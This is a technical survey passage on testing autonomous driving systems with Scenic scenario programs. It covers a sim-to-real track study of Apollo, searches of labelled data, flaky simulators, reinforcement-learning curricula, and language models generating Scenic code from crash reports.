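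VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, and about 2% violated the specification. When the researchers plotted the failures by start delay and walking distance, most formed one cluster. Others occurred at long delays, which the track equipment could not easily reproduce. The researchers chose seven test cases for the track: two failures from the main cluster (F1 and F2), two safe cases surrounded by other safe cases (S1 and S2), and three safe cases so close to failures that a small timing error on the track might make them unsafe (M1 to M3).

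On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a low platform. The researchers wanted the dummy to start when the car came within a set distance, but the platform did not support this, so they started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the dummy by hand when the countdown ended. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs.

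| Test case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Track runs | Closest distance on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 4 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 4 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 2 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 5 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 3 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 3 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 2 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 |

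Of the eight track runs of cases that failed in simulation, five (62.5%) were unsafe, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 (93.3%) were safe. If all the runs were independent, chance would produce a difference this large less than one time in 100. But the runs cover only seven cases, and runs of the same case share their settings, so the evidence is weaker than that.

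The unsafe run of M3 supports the way the researchers chose the cases. In simulation, the car stayed further from the pedestrian in M3 than in S1, so distance alone did not indicate a risk. The researchers had marked M3 as marginal because similar settings failed.

The study provides less evidence about real failures that the simulation missed. The two robustly safe cases had five track runs in total, and in one run the car came within 2.79 m, only 29 cm more than the limit.

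The researchers replayed the recorded data to find probable causes for the six unsafe runs. In four, Apollo's planner switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In the collision, Apollo's perception lost the pedestrian for at least a second. In the remaining run, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The paper gives causes only for the track runs, so it does not show that the same faults caused the simulated failures.

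### Comparing the trajectories

A simulation can predict the right outcome and still get the car's movement wrong. To measure the error in movement, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with accurate position logs, extracted the actual timings, and simulated each run five times with those timings.

They compared the trajectories with two measures. The Skorokhod distance gives the worst deviation between two timed trajectories, in space or in time. It is 1 if the trajectories differ by 1 m at a single point, or if one lags the other by 1 second throughout. Dynamic time warping, as normalised here, gives an average deviation over the whole trajectory, so a 1 m difference at a single point hardly affects it.

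| Measure | Track against simulation | Simulation against simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Skorokhod distance | 5.05 to 10.88 | 1.11 to 3.67 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.90 to 1.39 | 0.17 to 0.37 |

The average deviations are around a metre, but the worst are several metres or seconds. The worst deviation matters for proving anything about the real car. If real and simulated trajectories never differed by more than some bound, a safety property that held in simulation by a margin larger than the bound would also hold on the road. The largest simulated margin among the seven cases was 3.45 m, but the smallest Skorokhod distance between track and simulation was about 5. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation was good enough to produce qualitatively similar runs but not to support guarantees about the real car.

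### Where the mismatch comes from

Some of the disagreement came from the track and not the simulator. Position errors could put the car in a slightly wrong place, and a person triggered the dummy by hand. If the car is moving at 5 m/s, triggering the dummy half a second late shifts the meeting point by 2.5 m, equal to the whole safety distance. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which changed its timing.

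Rendering is harder to assess. The simulated laser scanner may return fewer points than a real one, and the camera images are synthetic. Fremont and colleagues note that even small rendering details could change what Apollo's networks detect. They built their virtual world from scans of a real place, which makes the streets more realistic. Newer methods train a neural network to render a recorded scene from new viewpoints, which could further reduce the difference between simulated and real sensor data. Neither approach makes the simulated car or pedestrian move more realistically.

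The simulated car turned visibly more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model how a slight uphill slope affected the car's dynamics.

The track test could not show how realistic the simulated pedestrian was, because the dummy followed the same script. In the run where Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, a real person might have done that, or might have stepped back, waved the car on or started to run. Agreement between simulation and track shows only that the car reacts similarly to the same scripted pedestrian.

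The engineer's distribution is a separate source of error that even a perfect simulator would not remove. Fremont and colleagues chose the ranges for the delay, distance and pause without measuring how people cross this junction, so the 2% failure rate is not an estimate of how often Apollo would come too close to a pedestrian in traffic.

### Finding the same situation in recorded data

A day of track testing covers a handful of cases. Carmakers and researchers already have large sets of real images in which people have labelled every object, and some of these images may show the situation that failed in simulation. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that finds them. The engineer describes the failing situation in a Scenic program, the algorithm returns the real scenes that match it, and she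 runs the detector on those images.

A labelled scene matches a program if the program could have generated it with a probability (or density) above zero. The algorithm compares only the properties that appear in both the label and the program. The scene may contain extra objects, so a program for two cars can match a street with five.

Consider a program that puts a car 4 to 10 m ahead of the ego and requires it not to be in an intersection. For each labelled scene, the algorithm works as follows:

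1. Work out which properties depend on which others. The other car's position depends on the ego's position and heading, so the ego comes first.
2. Choose which labelled object stands for each object in the program.
3. Write the first property as a formula, here "the ego's position is on the road and equals the labelled position". Pass it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether a formula with arithmetic has a solution.
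4. If there is a solution, replace the property with its labelled value and go on to the next one. If there is none, drop this assignment of objects and every other assignment that starts with the same failed part.
5. When every property has passed, check the `require` statements.

The scene matches if any assignment passes all the steps. The solver has to check some properties together. For example, if two cars stand on either side of a random point on the kerb, the solver must find one point that fits both.

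A program written to generate scenes usually needs looser constraints before it can be used as a query. By default, a Scenic car faces exactly along the road, but hardly any real car does, so the program would match almost no recorded scenes. Kim and colleagues' queries let cars deviate from the road's direction by up to 15 degrees.

A normal distribution gives every distance some probability, so `left of car by Normal(2, 0.1)` also matches a car 15 m away. An engineer who wants to match only distances near 2 m has to use `Range` or a truncated normal distribution.

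Kim and colleagues tested the search on 700 nuScenes images recorded in Boston, each with at most four labelled objects. Three people searched the same images by hand, and the manual count in the table includes only images that all three chose.

| Scenario | All three people | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in an intersection, crossing or facing the ego | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing the ego's path in an intersection | 5 | 7 |
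| Ego driving against traffic, another vehicle within 10 m | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the three people had agreed on. It also found 20 others, 12 of which the people had overlooked. The other eight were wrong because of errors in the dataset, such as a label that put a pedestrian in the intersection when the image showed her on the pavement beside it.

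Each search took between 7 and 40 minutes of computing time, so all five took at least 68 minutes. The people needed about an hour on average for all five. The algorithm saves labour but was not faster in this test. Its running time also rises steeply with the number of objects, because it may have to try every way of matching the program's objects to the labelled ones. There are 30,240 ways to match five program objects to ten labelled ones. When the researchers told the algorithm which object was which, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of objects.

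Kim and colleagues tested only the search for matching images. They did not run a detector on those images, so they did not measure how often simulated perception failures also occur on real ones. They call that step straightforward, but two problems could make the comparison misleading. First, the labels give only the position, heading and type of each object, so the orange car that VerifAI found behind traffic cones would match cars of every colour, and the detector might do well on most of them. Second, matching ignores how likely a scene is. The real images might all show cars 10 m ahead while the simulated ones spread evenly from 4 to 10 m. A detector that fails on close cars would then look better on real images even if rendering made no difference.

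Rare situations are another difficulty because recorded data contain few dangerous scenes. Here the most hazardous scenario matched two of 700 images, too few to confirm or rule out a failure. Kim and colleagues point out that an empty result is still useful because a company can use it to see which scenes to record next.

*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to recordings over time. The labels must also include each vehicle's action at each moment, such as following a lane or changing lanes, and a neural network can supply several possible actions when its prediction is uncertain. The algorithm checks whether the program could have produced the first scene and then whether each agent's actions fit the behaviour specified in the program. Suppose the program makes a car change lanes when the car ahead is closer than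 a random threshold between 1 and 15 m. At 8 m, both following the lane and changing lanes fit, because the threshold could be above or below 8 m. At 20 m, only following the lane fits. Kim and colleagues report that the algorithm was more accurate than commercial vision-language models and orders of magnitude faster.

A recording cannot replace a closed-loop test. If the system under test brakes earlier than the recorded driver did, the remaining images no longer show what its camera would see. The method is therefore better suited to testing perception and the prediction of other vehicles' movements than to testing complete driving systems.

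### Different results from identical inputs

Repeated simulations of the same run can also give different results, which weakens any comparison with reality. Fremont and colleagues simulated each run five times, and the results varied even though the LGSVL simulator is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Software testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with nothing changed.

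In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran each test ten times in CARLA or in the driving simulator BeamNG, fixing random seeds where the simulator allowed it. In most setups they checked four requirements: keeping to the lane, keeping clear of vehicles, keeping clear of static objects, and reaching the destination. The last column gives the range across these requirements.

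| Driving system | Simulator | Tests | Tests that both passed and failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in driver | CARLA | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| Pylot, several networks and a conventional controller | CARLA | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| Transfuser, a single network | CARLA | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG's built-in driver, in town | BeamNG | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG's built-in driver, alone on one lane | BeamNG | 1,000 | 1% (lane keeping only) |

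Flakiness depends on the driving system as well as the simulator. Pylot and Transfuser both ran in CARLA, but Transfuser's lane-keeping results changed far more often between runs of the same test. Amini and colleagues suggest that small differences between images directly affect the output of Transfuser's single network, while Pylot's separate controller corrects some of them.

They also watched videos of 40 flaky tests. In one, the streets vanished beneath the car, which is physically impossible. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. The other 28 looked like ordinary driving whose outcome varied between runs, such as hitting a bicycle in one run and just missing it in another.

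*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) repeated 128 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a later version of Transfuser. In 40 of them (31.3%), the number of rule violations varied between runs. One scenario at a four-way stop ended in four different ways, from a safe crossing to several collisions. The number of collisions with other vehicles varied most, and the number with pedestrians never varied. In another simulator, MetaDrive, with a different driving agent, all 200 scenarios gave the same result every time. ScenicRules uses MetaDrive, so this variation is probably a smaller problem for its results than for studies in CARLA.

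Osikowicz and colleagues suspect several causes of differences between repeated runs of a simulation. Tasks that run at the same time may finish in a different order, and floating-point rounding depends on the order of the additions. Some code may use the computer's clock instead of simulated time. Game engines such as the one behind CARLA also prioritize fast graphics over exact repeatability. At a junction, a difference of centimetres can decide which car goes first.

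Other studies report lower rates. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky and removed them from its dataset. Removing them keeps the data clean but may discard situations in which the car is only just safe.

### How flakiness affects the search

A search that runs each test once can miss failures. Amini and colleagues compared random search that ran each test once with random search that ran each test ten times and kept the worst result. When they tested whether Pylot kept clear of other vehicles, repeated runs found 66 failing tests in 1,000, and single runs found 19. For lane keeping in BeamNG, repeated runs found 669 and single runs found 240. Repeated runs used ten times as many simulations, so they found fewer failing tests per simulation. An engineer limited to a fixed number of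 simulations might do better to run a wider variety of tests and repeat only the suspicious ones.

Their results for CARLA's built-in driver are hard to reconcile. On the requirement to keep clear of other vehicles, 645 tests failed at least once in ten runs, and only 66 of those also passed at least once, so about 580 must have failed every time. Yet the single-run search found no failures. The results for the driver's other three requirements have the same mismatch. For example, about 725 tests must have failed every time on keeping clear of static objects, but the single-run search found only 122 failures. The results for Pylot and BeamNG do not have this mismatch.

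Flakiness also misleads samplers that learn from earlier results. Suppose a test fails in one run out of ten. If it fails the first time, cross-entropy sampling shifts towards its values, although they may be no worse than neighbouring ones. If it passes, the search may never return to it. An engineer who reruns the counterexample once has a 90% chance of seeing it pass and may then dismiss a real weakness. She would need 22 reruns for a 90% chance of seeing the failure again.

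The same problem arises when failures are diagnosed by changing one feature at a time, as in the work on SqueezeDet and TaxiNet. If a failure disappears after the car's colour changes, the colour may be responsible, or the run may have gone differently by chance. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) studies a related technique, which removes parts of a failing test to find the smallest version that still fails. One of its two case studies involves randomness in the algorithm, and the other, on a mobile robot, involves variation in how the software executes.

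Repeating every test takes many simulations, so Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from one run whether a test is flaky. Using these predictions to decide when to rerun a test reduced the search for Pylot from 10,000 simulations to 3,631. Its worst-case scores were better than those from single runs, but not as good as those from running every test ten times.

### The case for simulation

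Osikowicz and colleagues do not think that flakiness nullifies earlier simulation studies. Its effect depends on how often and how much results change between runs, and the results for most of the requirements they checked in CARLA varied little. They recommend measuring flakiness before an experiment, with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, and comparing methods with statistical tests over repeated runs.

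Real tests vary too. In five track runs of M2, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. A simulator that produced the same distance every time would hide this sensitivity. But variation caused by a software bug is different from variation in how people and cars behave. Engineers who want to simulate varied behavior should put it in the scenario program, where they can control it.

Amini and colleagues similarly argue against discarding flaky tests, because most of the variations they observed were physically plausible and could reveal real faults. Fremont and colleagues suggest using the variation to choose track tests. A failure that occurs in every simulation run is more likely to recur on the track, while one that occurs in only some runs may indicate that the driving system is too sensitive to small changes. Another option is to run a test in more than one simulator. *Simulator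 Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats failures that simulators agree on as more reliable than failures that only one of them produces.

The strongest practical argument for simulation is the time it saves. At 25 runs per half-day, the 1,294 simulated tests would have taken about 52 half-days on the track. If 2% of randomly chosen settings were unsafe on the track, as in simulation, the team would have needed about 50 runs on average, or a full day after setting up, to see one unsafe run. The cases chosen by simulation produced five unsafe runs in eight. The real advantage was probably smaller, since one of the 15 runs predicted to be safe was also unsafe, which suggests that the track failure rate was above 2%.

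## Scenario programs as environments for reinforcement learning

A scenario program can provide both the environment in which a driving system learns and the tests it faces afterwards. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error over many episodes, each of which might be one drive across a junction. The environment sets the starting state and the other road users for each episode. At every step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns the next observation and a reward, such as +1 for reaching the goal or −1 for a collision. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward.

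An agent that always meets the same few situations can memorise them. If the crossing car always arrives after four seconds, the agent earns as much reward by braking after four seconds as by watching for the car. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) trained camera-based agents in CARLA and tested them at junctions they had not trained on. In the lighter traffic, the agent trained on a fixed set of scenarios crossed successfully in 45% of tests, compared with 71% for the agent trained on random scenarios.

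### A program behind a standard interface

Most reinforcement-learning software expects an environment to provide two functions. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them, `reset()` starts an episode and returns the first observation, and `step(action)` returns the next observation, the reward, and two flags. The flags distinguish a real ending, such as reaching a goal, from a cut-off, such as a time limit, after which more reward could have followed. *Gymnasium* (2024) presents the maintained version of this interface, which began as OpenAI Gym.

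Azad, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Programmatic Modeling and Generation of Real-Time Strategic Soccer Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, put Scenic behind the Gym interface. They used Google Research Football, a soccer simulator, and presented the work at the AAAI conference in 2022. An episode runs like this:

1. On `reset`, Scenic samples a scene from the program and places the players and the ball in the simulator.
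2. On `step`, the interface passes the learner's action to a server that runs the Scenic program.
3. The server works out the actions of all the other players from their behaviours and sends every action to the simulator.
4. The simulator advances, and the server passes the new observation and the reward back to the learner.
5. The episode ends when a termination condition holds, here a goal, a ball out of play or a change of possession.

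A Scenic monitor can also compute the reward at each step, so one program can define the starting states, the opponents and the goal of learning.

Scenic's requirements on a whole run work poorly in reinforcement learning. Scenic discards a simulation that violates one, but by then the agent has already acted in it. If the training software drops such episodes, the agent learns nothing from the cases in which its own actions broke the requirement. Ending the episode with a penalty instead lets the agent learn from these cases.

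The extra layer also slows simulation. Azad and colleagues ran 20,000 steps in 74 seconds with the simulator alone and in 222 seconds through Scenic, or about 90 steps per second. At that rate, five million steps take about 15 hours in one process, or about an hour across the 16 parallel workers they used, not counting network training. They attribute part of the delay to a scenario file that their interface rewrites for every episode.

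The engineer must also decide which actions the learner can take. Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving*, built MATS-Gym, which connects Scenic and CARLA to reinforcement learning with several learners at once. They trained four cars to cross a junction together. Cars that chose their own throttle and steering, or a point to drive to, crashed often early in training. Cars that chose only high-level commands, which a built-in controller carried out, rarely crashed but often blocked one another and finished less of their routes. These results come from a single training run for each kind of action.

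### Soccer scenarios written in Scenic

A full match has 22 players, and even its easy version remains unsolved after 50 million training steps. Azad and colleagues therefore wrote 13 smaller scenarios in Scenic, nine for defending and four for attacking. They trained an agent on each for five million steps with PPO, using 10 random seeds. An episode ends at the first goal, so the average goal difference lies between −1 and +1. A good attacker should average close to +1 and a good defender close to 0.

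The agents reached about 0.5 in an easy crossing scenario, with one defender and a goalkeeper in the penalty box, but learned almost nothing in a hard one, where three opponents guarded two attackers.

By default, the simulator's own rule-based players control the opponents. In a scenario meant to train defence against crosses, these players kept passing the ball around and never crossed it. Azad and colleagues wrote the missing behaviour in Scenic, here in simplified form:

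```
behavior CrossBall(teammates):
    do MoveToPosition(Point on crossingArea)
    do HighPassTo(Uniform(*teammates))
    do HoldPosition()
```

The winger runs to a random point and crosses to a random teammate, so the defenders cannot memorise one cross.

To test generalisation, Azad and colleagues wrote a second program for each scenario, with the same formation and behaviours but different starting positions. In one scenario, two attackers had to pass and shoot from the left side of the field. The agent scored about 0.6 there, but its performance fell sharply when the same players started on the right. Performance dropped clearly in most attacking scenarios and less in the defending ones. They suspect that the defending agents generalised better because their starting positions had varied more during training. Attack and defence differ in other ways too, so a cleaner test would train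 agents on the same attacking scenario twice, once with a narrow range of starting positions and once with a wide range.

The training and test distributions are both short programs, so a reader can see exactly how they differ. Many other benchmarks generate their levels from random numbers, which makes it hard to judge how similar the training and test levels are.

A scenario program can also expose a weakness in an agent that looks strong. One published agent won full matches against an easy opponent by almost seven goals on average. Azad and colleagues put two of its teammates in unmarked positions near the opposing goal. The simulator's own players would have run towards the ball, so a Scenic behaviour kept these two near the goal and onside. The agent rarely used them, and its average goal difference was 0.1. After five million more training steps on a mirror image of the scenario, it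 scored 0.67 on the original. Azad and colleagues don't report whether the retrained agent still won full matches by as much, and retraining on hard cases can erode older skills.

Behaviours can also help an agent start learning. For five scenarios in which PPO struggled, the researchers wrote simple policies in Scenic. In one, the player sprints towards the goal, swerves at random left or right of the goalkeeper, and shoots. Each policy produced 8,000 example steps, less than 0.2% of the number used in training. The agent first learned to imitate these examples (behaviour cloning), then trained with PPO for five million steps as before. Over three seeds, this gave significantly better results than PPO alone in three scenarios and similar results in the other two. The examples probably helped because only goals earn a reward, so an agent that never scores by chance gets no reward to learn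 from.

### Choosing the next task

Sampling every episode at random from a program is called domain randomisation. It spends many episodes on tasks that the agent has mastered or cannot yet attempt. Curriculum learning instead moves from easier to harder tasks. An engineer can write the sequence by hand. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), for example, an agent crosses a map of a burning forest, starting with easier versions of the map. An automatic curriculum needs a score for each task:

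- **Learning progress** is the recent change in the agent's success rate.
- **Learnability** is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the success rate. It peaks when the agent succeeds half the time.
- **Regret** is the best achievable average reward minus the agent's own.

Here are four invented tasks, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| Task | Earlier success | Success now | Best possible | Progress | Learnability | Regret | Failure rate |
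|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty junction | 94% | 95% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Left turn, moderate traffic | 30% | 45% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Left turn, fast traffic | 2% | 2% | 60% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Junction blocked by a lorry | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Progress and learnability are highest in the moderate traffic, where the agent is improving. Regret is highest, by a small margin, in the fast traffic, which a better driver could often handle. Only the failure rate is highest at the blocked junction, where there is nothing to learn.

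The best possible reward is usually unknown, so Brunnbauer and colleagues estimated regret as the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a task minus the return it currently expects. If the agent has never succeeded at a task, its highest return is low, so the estimate cannot distinguish a difficult task from an impossible one.

The Scenic program varied five things at a junction: the ego's route, the number of other vehicles, their speed, whether they kept a safe distance and whether they obeyed traffic lights. In each round, MATS-Gym either generated new values or replayed an earlier scenario from a buffer, giving priority to scenarios with high regret and those not used recently. After each newly generated scenario, an optimiser adjusted the generator towards values with higher regret. The generator soon moved towards straight crossings with few, careful vehicles, which suited an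 agent at the start of training.

Brunnbauer and colleagues compared this method with domain randomisation and with replay alone, over 150,000 steps and three seeds. Its training scores were the highest, but this is weak evidence because its tasks were easier. On 12 held-out scenarios, the three methods did about equally well at first, but domain randomisation later lost more of its performance than the other two. Adapting the Scenic parameters therefore gave a modest gain, most of which replay alone also achieved.

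### Larger gains without a scenario language

Abouelazm and colleagues found a clearer gain with a similar method. They described each scenario as a graph of positions along the road, each of which could be empty or hold a car or an obstacle. A "teacher" kept a buffer of 1,000 scenarios with high estimated regret and repeatedly made small changes to them, such as adding a vehicle or moving the goal. The table gives the success rate at unfamiliar junctions without traffic lights, halfway through training and at the end. Traffic density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum.

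| Traffic density | Random, halfway | Curriculum, halfway | Random, end | Curriculum, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | not reported | not reported | 71% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 58% | 55% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 50% | 35% | 56% |

The advantage was largest halfway through training, so part of it comes from faster learning. The figures are whole numbers, so each probably comes from 100 tests. If so, chance could explain the 9-point gap in the lightest traffic but probably not the 21-point gap in the densest. Both agents still failed often, and the study gives no results for repeated training runs.

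Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, worked at a far larger scale, using GPUDrive, a simulator that runs hundreds of scenarios at once on a graphics processor, with traffic from Waymo's recordings. One policy controlled all the learning vehicles. When they trained on 1,000 scenarios, the curriculum reached 99% success on unseen scenarios a billion steps earlier than random sampling and cut training time by 77%. If time is proportional to steps, that is about 0.3 billion steps instead of 1.3 billion. With 80,000 scenarios, choosing by learnability saved 72% of the steps, but a simple rule that favoured crowded scenes did equally well.

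The choice of score mattered. An estimate of regret that counted outcomes worse than expected, as well as better ones, favoured scenes with crashes. With 1,000 scenarios, it barely beat random sampling. Random sampling also reached 99% eventually, so the curriculum mainly saved computing time.

Neither study used a scenario language. GPUDrive identifies each recorded scenario by a number, so the curriculum can choose among recordings but cannot change them. Koprulu and colleagues would like to move vehicles, add new ones or edit their goals, provided that the scene stays drivable. A Scenic program already allows such changes, since its parameters can vary and its requirements reject impossible scenes. However, batched simulators handle millions of vehicle actions per second, while the soccer interface ran at about 90 steps per second in one process. A scenario language would need much faster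 sampling and execution to support training at that scale.

### Testing an agent after training

An engineer can vary a trained agent's environment to see where the agent fails, as Dreossi and colleagues did in the pole-balancing study described earlier. They tested a network that had trained with PPO for 100,000 episodes on cart-pole, a task from OpenAI Gym. VerifAI's documentation also lists the mass of the cart among the features varied in the test.

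During training, an episode counted as a failure if the pole leaned more than 12 degrees or the cart moved more than 2.4 m from the centre. For the test, the researchers loosened these limits to about 12.6 degrees and 2.5 m so that a run just over the training limits would still pass. If the samples were random, the 38 failures in 1,000 tests imply a failure rate of about 2.6% to 5% over the chosen ranges.

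The standard cart-pole task fixes the masses and the pole's length, so the network is trained on only one cart and one pole. Its failures when these quantities change show how far it generalizes to other carts. A controller for a real machine faces the same problem when its load changes. The obvious fix would be to vary the same quantities during training.

In the hill-climbing study, Dreossi and colleagues used VerifAI to search for combinations of training algorithm and training length that work on mountain car, another Gym exercise. The car's engine is weak, so it has to rock back and forth to gain momentum. The score was the negative of the car's distance from the flag at the top. They published no figures on which algorithm did best. Such a search takes a lot of computation because each test is a complete training run. Results in reinforcement learning also vary with the random seed,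 so a combination that worked once may fail the next time.

### A designer's distribution or an adversary's

Domain randomisation trains the agent on a distribution written by the designer, so the agent learns to do well on average and rare dangers have little influence on training. An adversary, a second program that chooses the tasks, can make those dangers common. But if the adversary is rewarded whenever the agent fails, it does best by choosing tasks that no agent can solve. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of adversarial randomisation, along with unstable training.

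*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a remedy called PAIRED. Two agents attempt each task, and the adversary receives the difference between their rewards. It gets nothing for a blocked junction because both agents fail, so it must find tasks that one agent can solve and the other cannot. In the experiments, agents trained this way performed better in unfamiliar environments than agents trained by domain randomisation or against a purely hostile adversary.

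Later results show the importance of removing impossible tasks. *No Regrets* (2024) scored robot-navigation tasks by the agent's failure rate. With only solvable tasks, this simple score performed as well as the paper's best method, which samples tasks by learnability. It did poorly when unsolvable tasks were included because it favoured them.

Scenic's requirements rule out overlapping cars, but they don't guarantee that a task has a solution. In the badly parked car scenario from the earlier sections, the gap is 10 to 20 m and the ego's speed is up to 15 m/s. If the ego brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 15²/16, or about 14 m, to stop from top speed. An adversary that controls the gap and the speed would soon choose 10 m and 15 m/s, where braking alone cannot prevent a crash if the car blocks the lane at once. The engineer can require the gap to exceed the stopping distance, but this also removes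 cases in which a good driver would steer around the car.

A solvable task can still be unrealistic. Regret does not measure how often a situation occurs, so a generator that controls whether other drivers obey traffic lights could produce a city in which nobody does. An agent trained there may refuse to move on green. Unrealistic frequencies matter most when the agent cannot see the danger. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for waiting at a blind corner and 50 for a collision, and a car comes in 1 episode out of 100. Driving on loses 0.5 points on average, so the agent learns to drive on. If a curriculum makes the car appear in 30 episodes out of 100, driving on loses 15 points on average, and the agent learns to wait every time. With a clear view, it could learn to wait only when a car is coming, and the extra practice would do little harm.

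Koprulu and colleagues found that agents trained with their curricula reached their goals sooner, but agents trained with random sampling used the road more like humans, partly because random sampling stayed closer to the recorded traffic. Scores based on realism did not help, because they changed which scenarios the agent practised but not what it was rewarded for.

*SceneStreamer* (2025) generates the other vehicles with a model trained on recorded traffic. Before a scenario is repeated in training, the model is given the path the agent drove last time and generates new traffic around it. The traffic therefore adapts to how the agent currently drives, without an adversary trying to make the agent fail. But the designer has no program in which to read or change probabilities such as how often a car pulls out.

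## Scenario programs written by language models

All the uses of scenario programs described so far, from finding failures to training agents, require an engineer who knows Scenic, the simulator's road map and the behaviours in its library. Crash reports and traffic rules already describe in prose much of what an engineer might want to simulate, and companies employ crash-reconstruction experts to rebuild accidents in simulation by hand. Language models write ordinary Python well, so several groups have tried to make them write scenario programs too.

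Asking a language model directly for a scenario program mostly fails. *ChatScene* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2024) found that the resulting code often did not compile or called functions that Scenic does not have, probably because so few Scenic programs exist to train on. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash on 123 descriptions of traffic situations without further help, and none of the resulting programs ran.

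### Compiling, running and matching

A program compiles if Scenic can translate it without an error. It runs if Scenic finds a scene that meets the requirements and the simulator plays it to the end. It matches if the simulated situation is the one described. A program can compile but not run, for instance because its requirements contradict each other or a behaviour uses a misspelt name that causes an error only when the simulation reaches that line.

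A program that runs may still not match. Suppose the description is "A pedestrian is standing on the pavement to the right of the ego", and a language model returns this invented program, shown without the line that names the map:

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model

ego = new Car
spot = new OrientedPoint on visible curb
new Pedestrian right of spot by 0.5
```

The program can put the pedestrian on the wrong side of the ego, although it looks correct and uses the word "right". `visible curb` includes the kerbs on both sides of the street, and each kerb point faces the way traffic flows beside it. Where traffic drives on the right, "right of `spot`" therefore means on the pavement, whichever side of the street `spot` is on. If the ego sees equal lengths of kerb on both sides of a two-way street, half of the scenes put the pedestrian on its left.

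Neither the compiler nor the simulator would report an error. A person who looked at one scene would have an even chance of seeing the pedestrian on the correct side and approving the program. With five scenes, the chance of missing the mistake falls to 1 in 32.

A check on positions would catch this error. Let *x* be the pedestrian's sideways distance from the centre of the ego, positive to the right. If lanes are 3.5 m wide, the pedestrian is 0.75 m wide and the ego is in the middle of its lane, *x* is about 2.6 m on the near pavement and −6.1 m on the far one. Testing *x* > 0 in the first scene of every run therefore shows which pavement the pedestrian is on. The engineer can write this test as a `require` statement, because it is part of the scenario's definition and not an evaluation of the car. She should write it herself, since a model that misread the geometry once may misread it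 again.

### From a crash report to a program

Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues (2024), in *ScenicNL*, started from California's collision reports on autonomous vehicles, the source that ScenicRules later used. Their system turns a report into a Scenic program in five steps:

1. *Find the objects.* A language model answers as three imaginary experts, who then compare their answers. For a collision between a Cruise car and a cyclist, one expert also listed the car's rear fender and another listed the intersection. The final answer kept only the car and the cyclist.
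2. *Match them to the simulator.* The model picks the closest object that CARLA offers for each one.
3. *List what is missing.* The model names the details that the report leaves out, such as the weather or the cyclist's behaviour, and proposes a probability distribution for each unknown quantity.
4. *Write the code.* The model writes the program section by section. Constrained decoding limits its output to text of a prescribed form, and the prompt for the final code includes three similar example programs.
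5. *Compile and correct.* The system compiles the unfinished program and returns any error to the model. In one case the model had chosen a valid CARLA lorry but left out the quotation marks around its name, and the error message was enough for it to correct the line.

The table compares the full system with simpler ways of prompting. Scenic experts scored accuracy from 0 to 5, based on how closely the program follows the report. The figures come from the paper's first version (May 2024), which the researchers later revised.

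| Method | Programs that compile | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | 1% | 2.3 |
| A few fixed examples in the prompt | 11% | 3.1 |
| Constrained decoding | 26% | 3.2 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | 1% | 3.9 |
| Full system | 90% | 4.1 |

Retrieved examples raised accuracy almost to the level of the full system, although hardly any of those programs compiled. So a program can follow a report well and still fail on a detail of syntax. The simpler methods did not receive compiler errors, so the gap in the middle column is hard to interpret. The experiment does not show how many of their programs would have compiled after one or two rounds of correction. The full system took about 110 seconds per program, compared with roughly one to eight seconds for the others.

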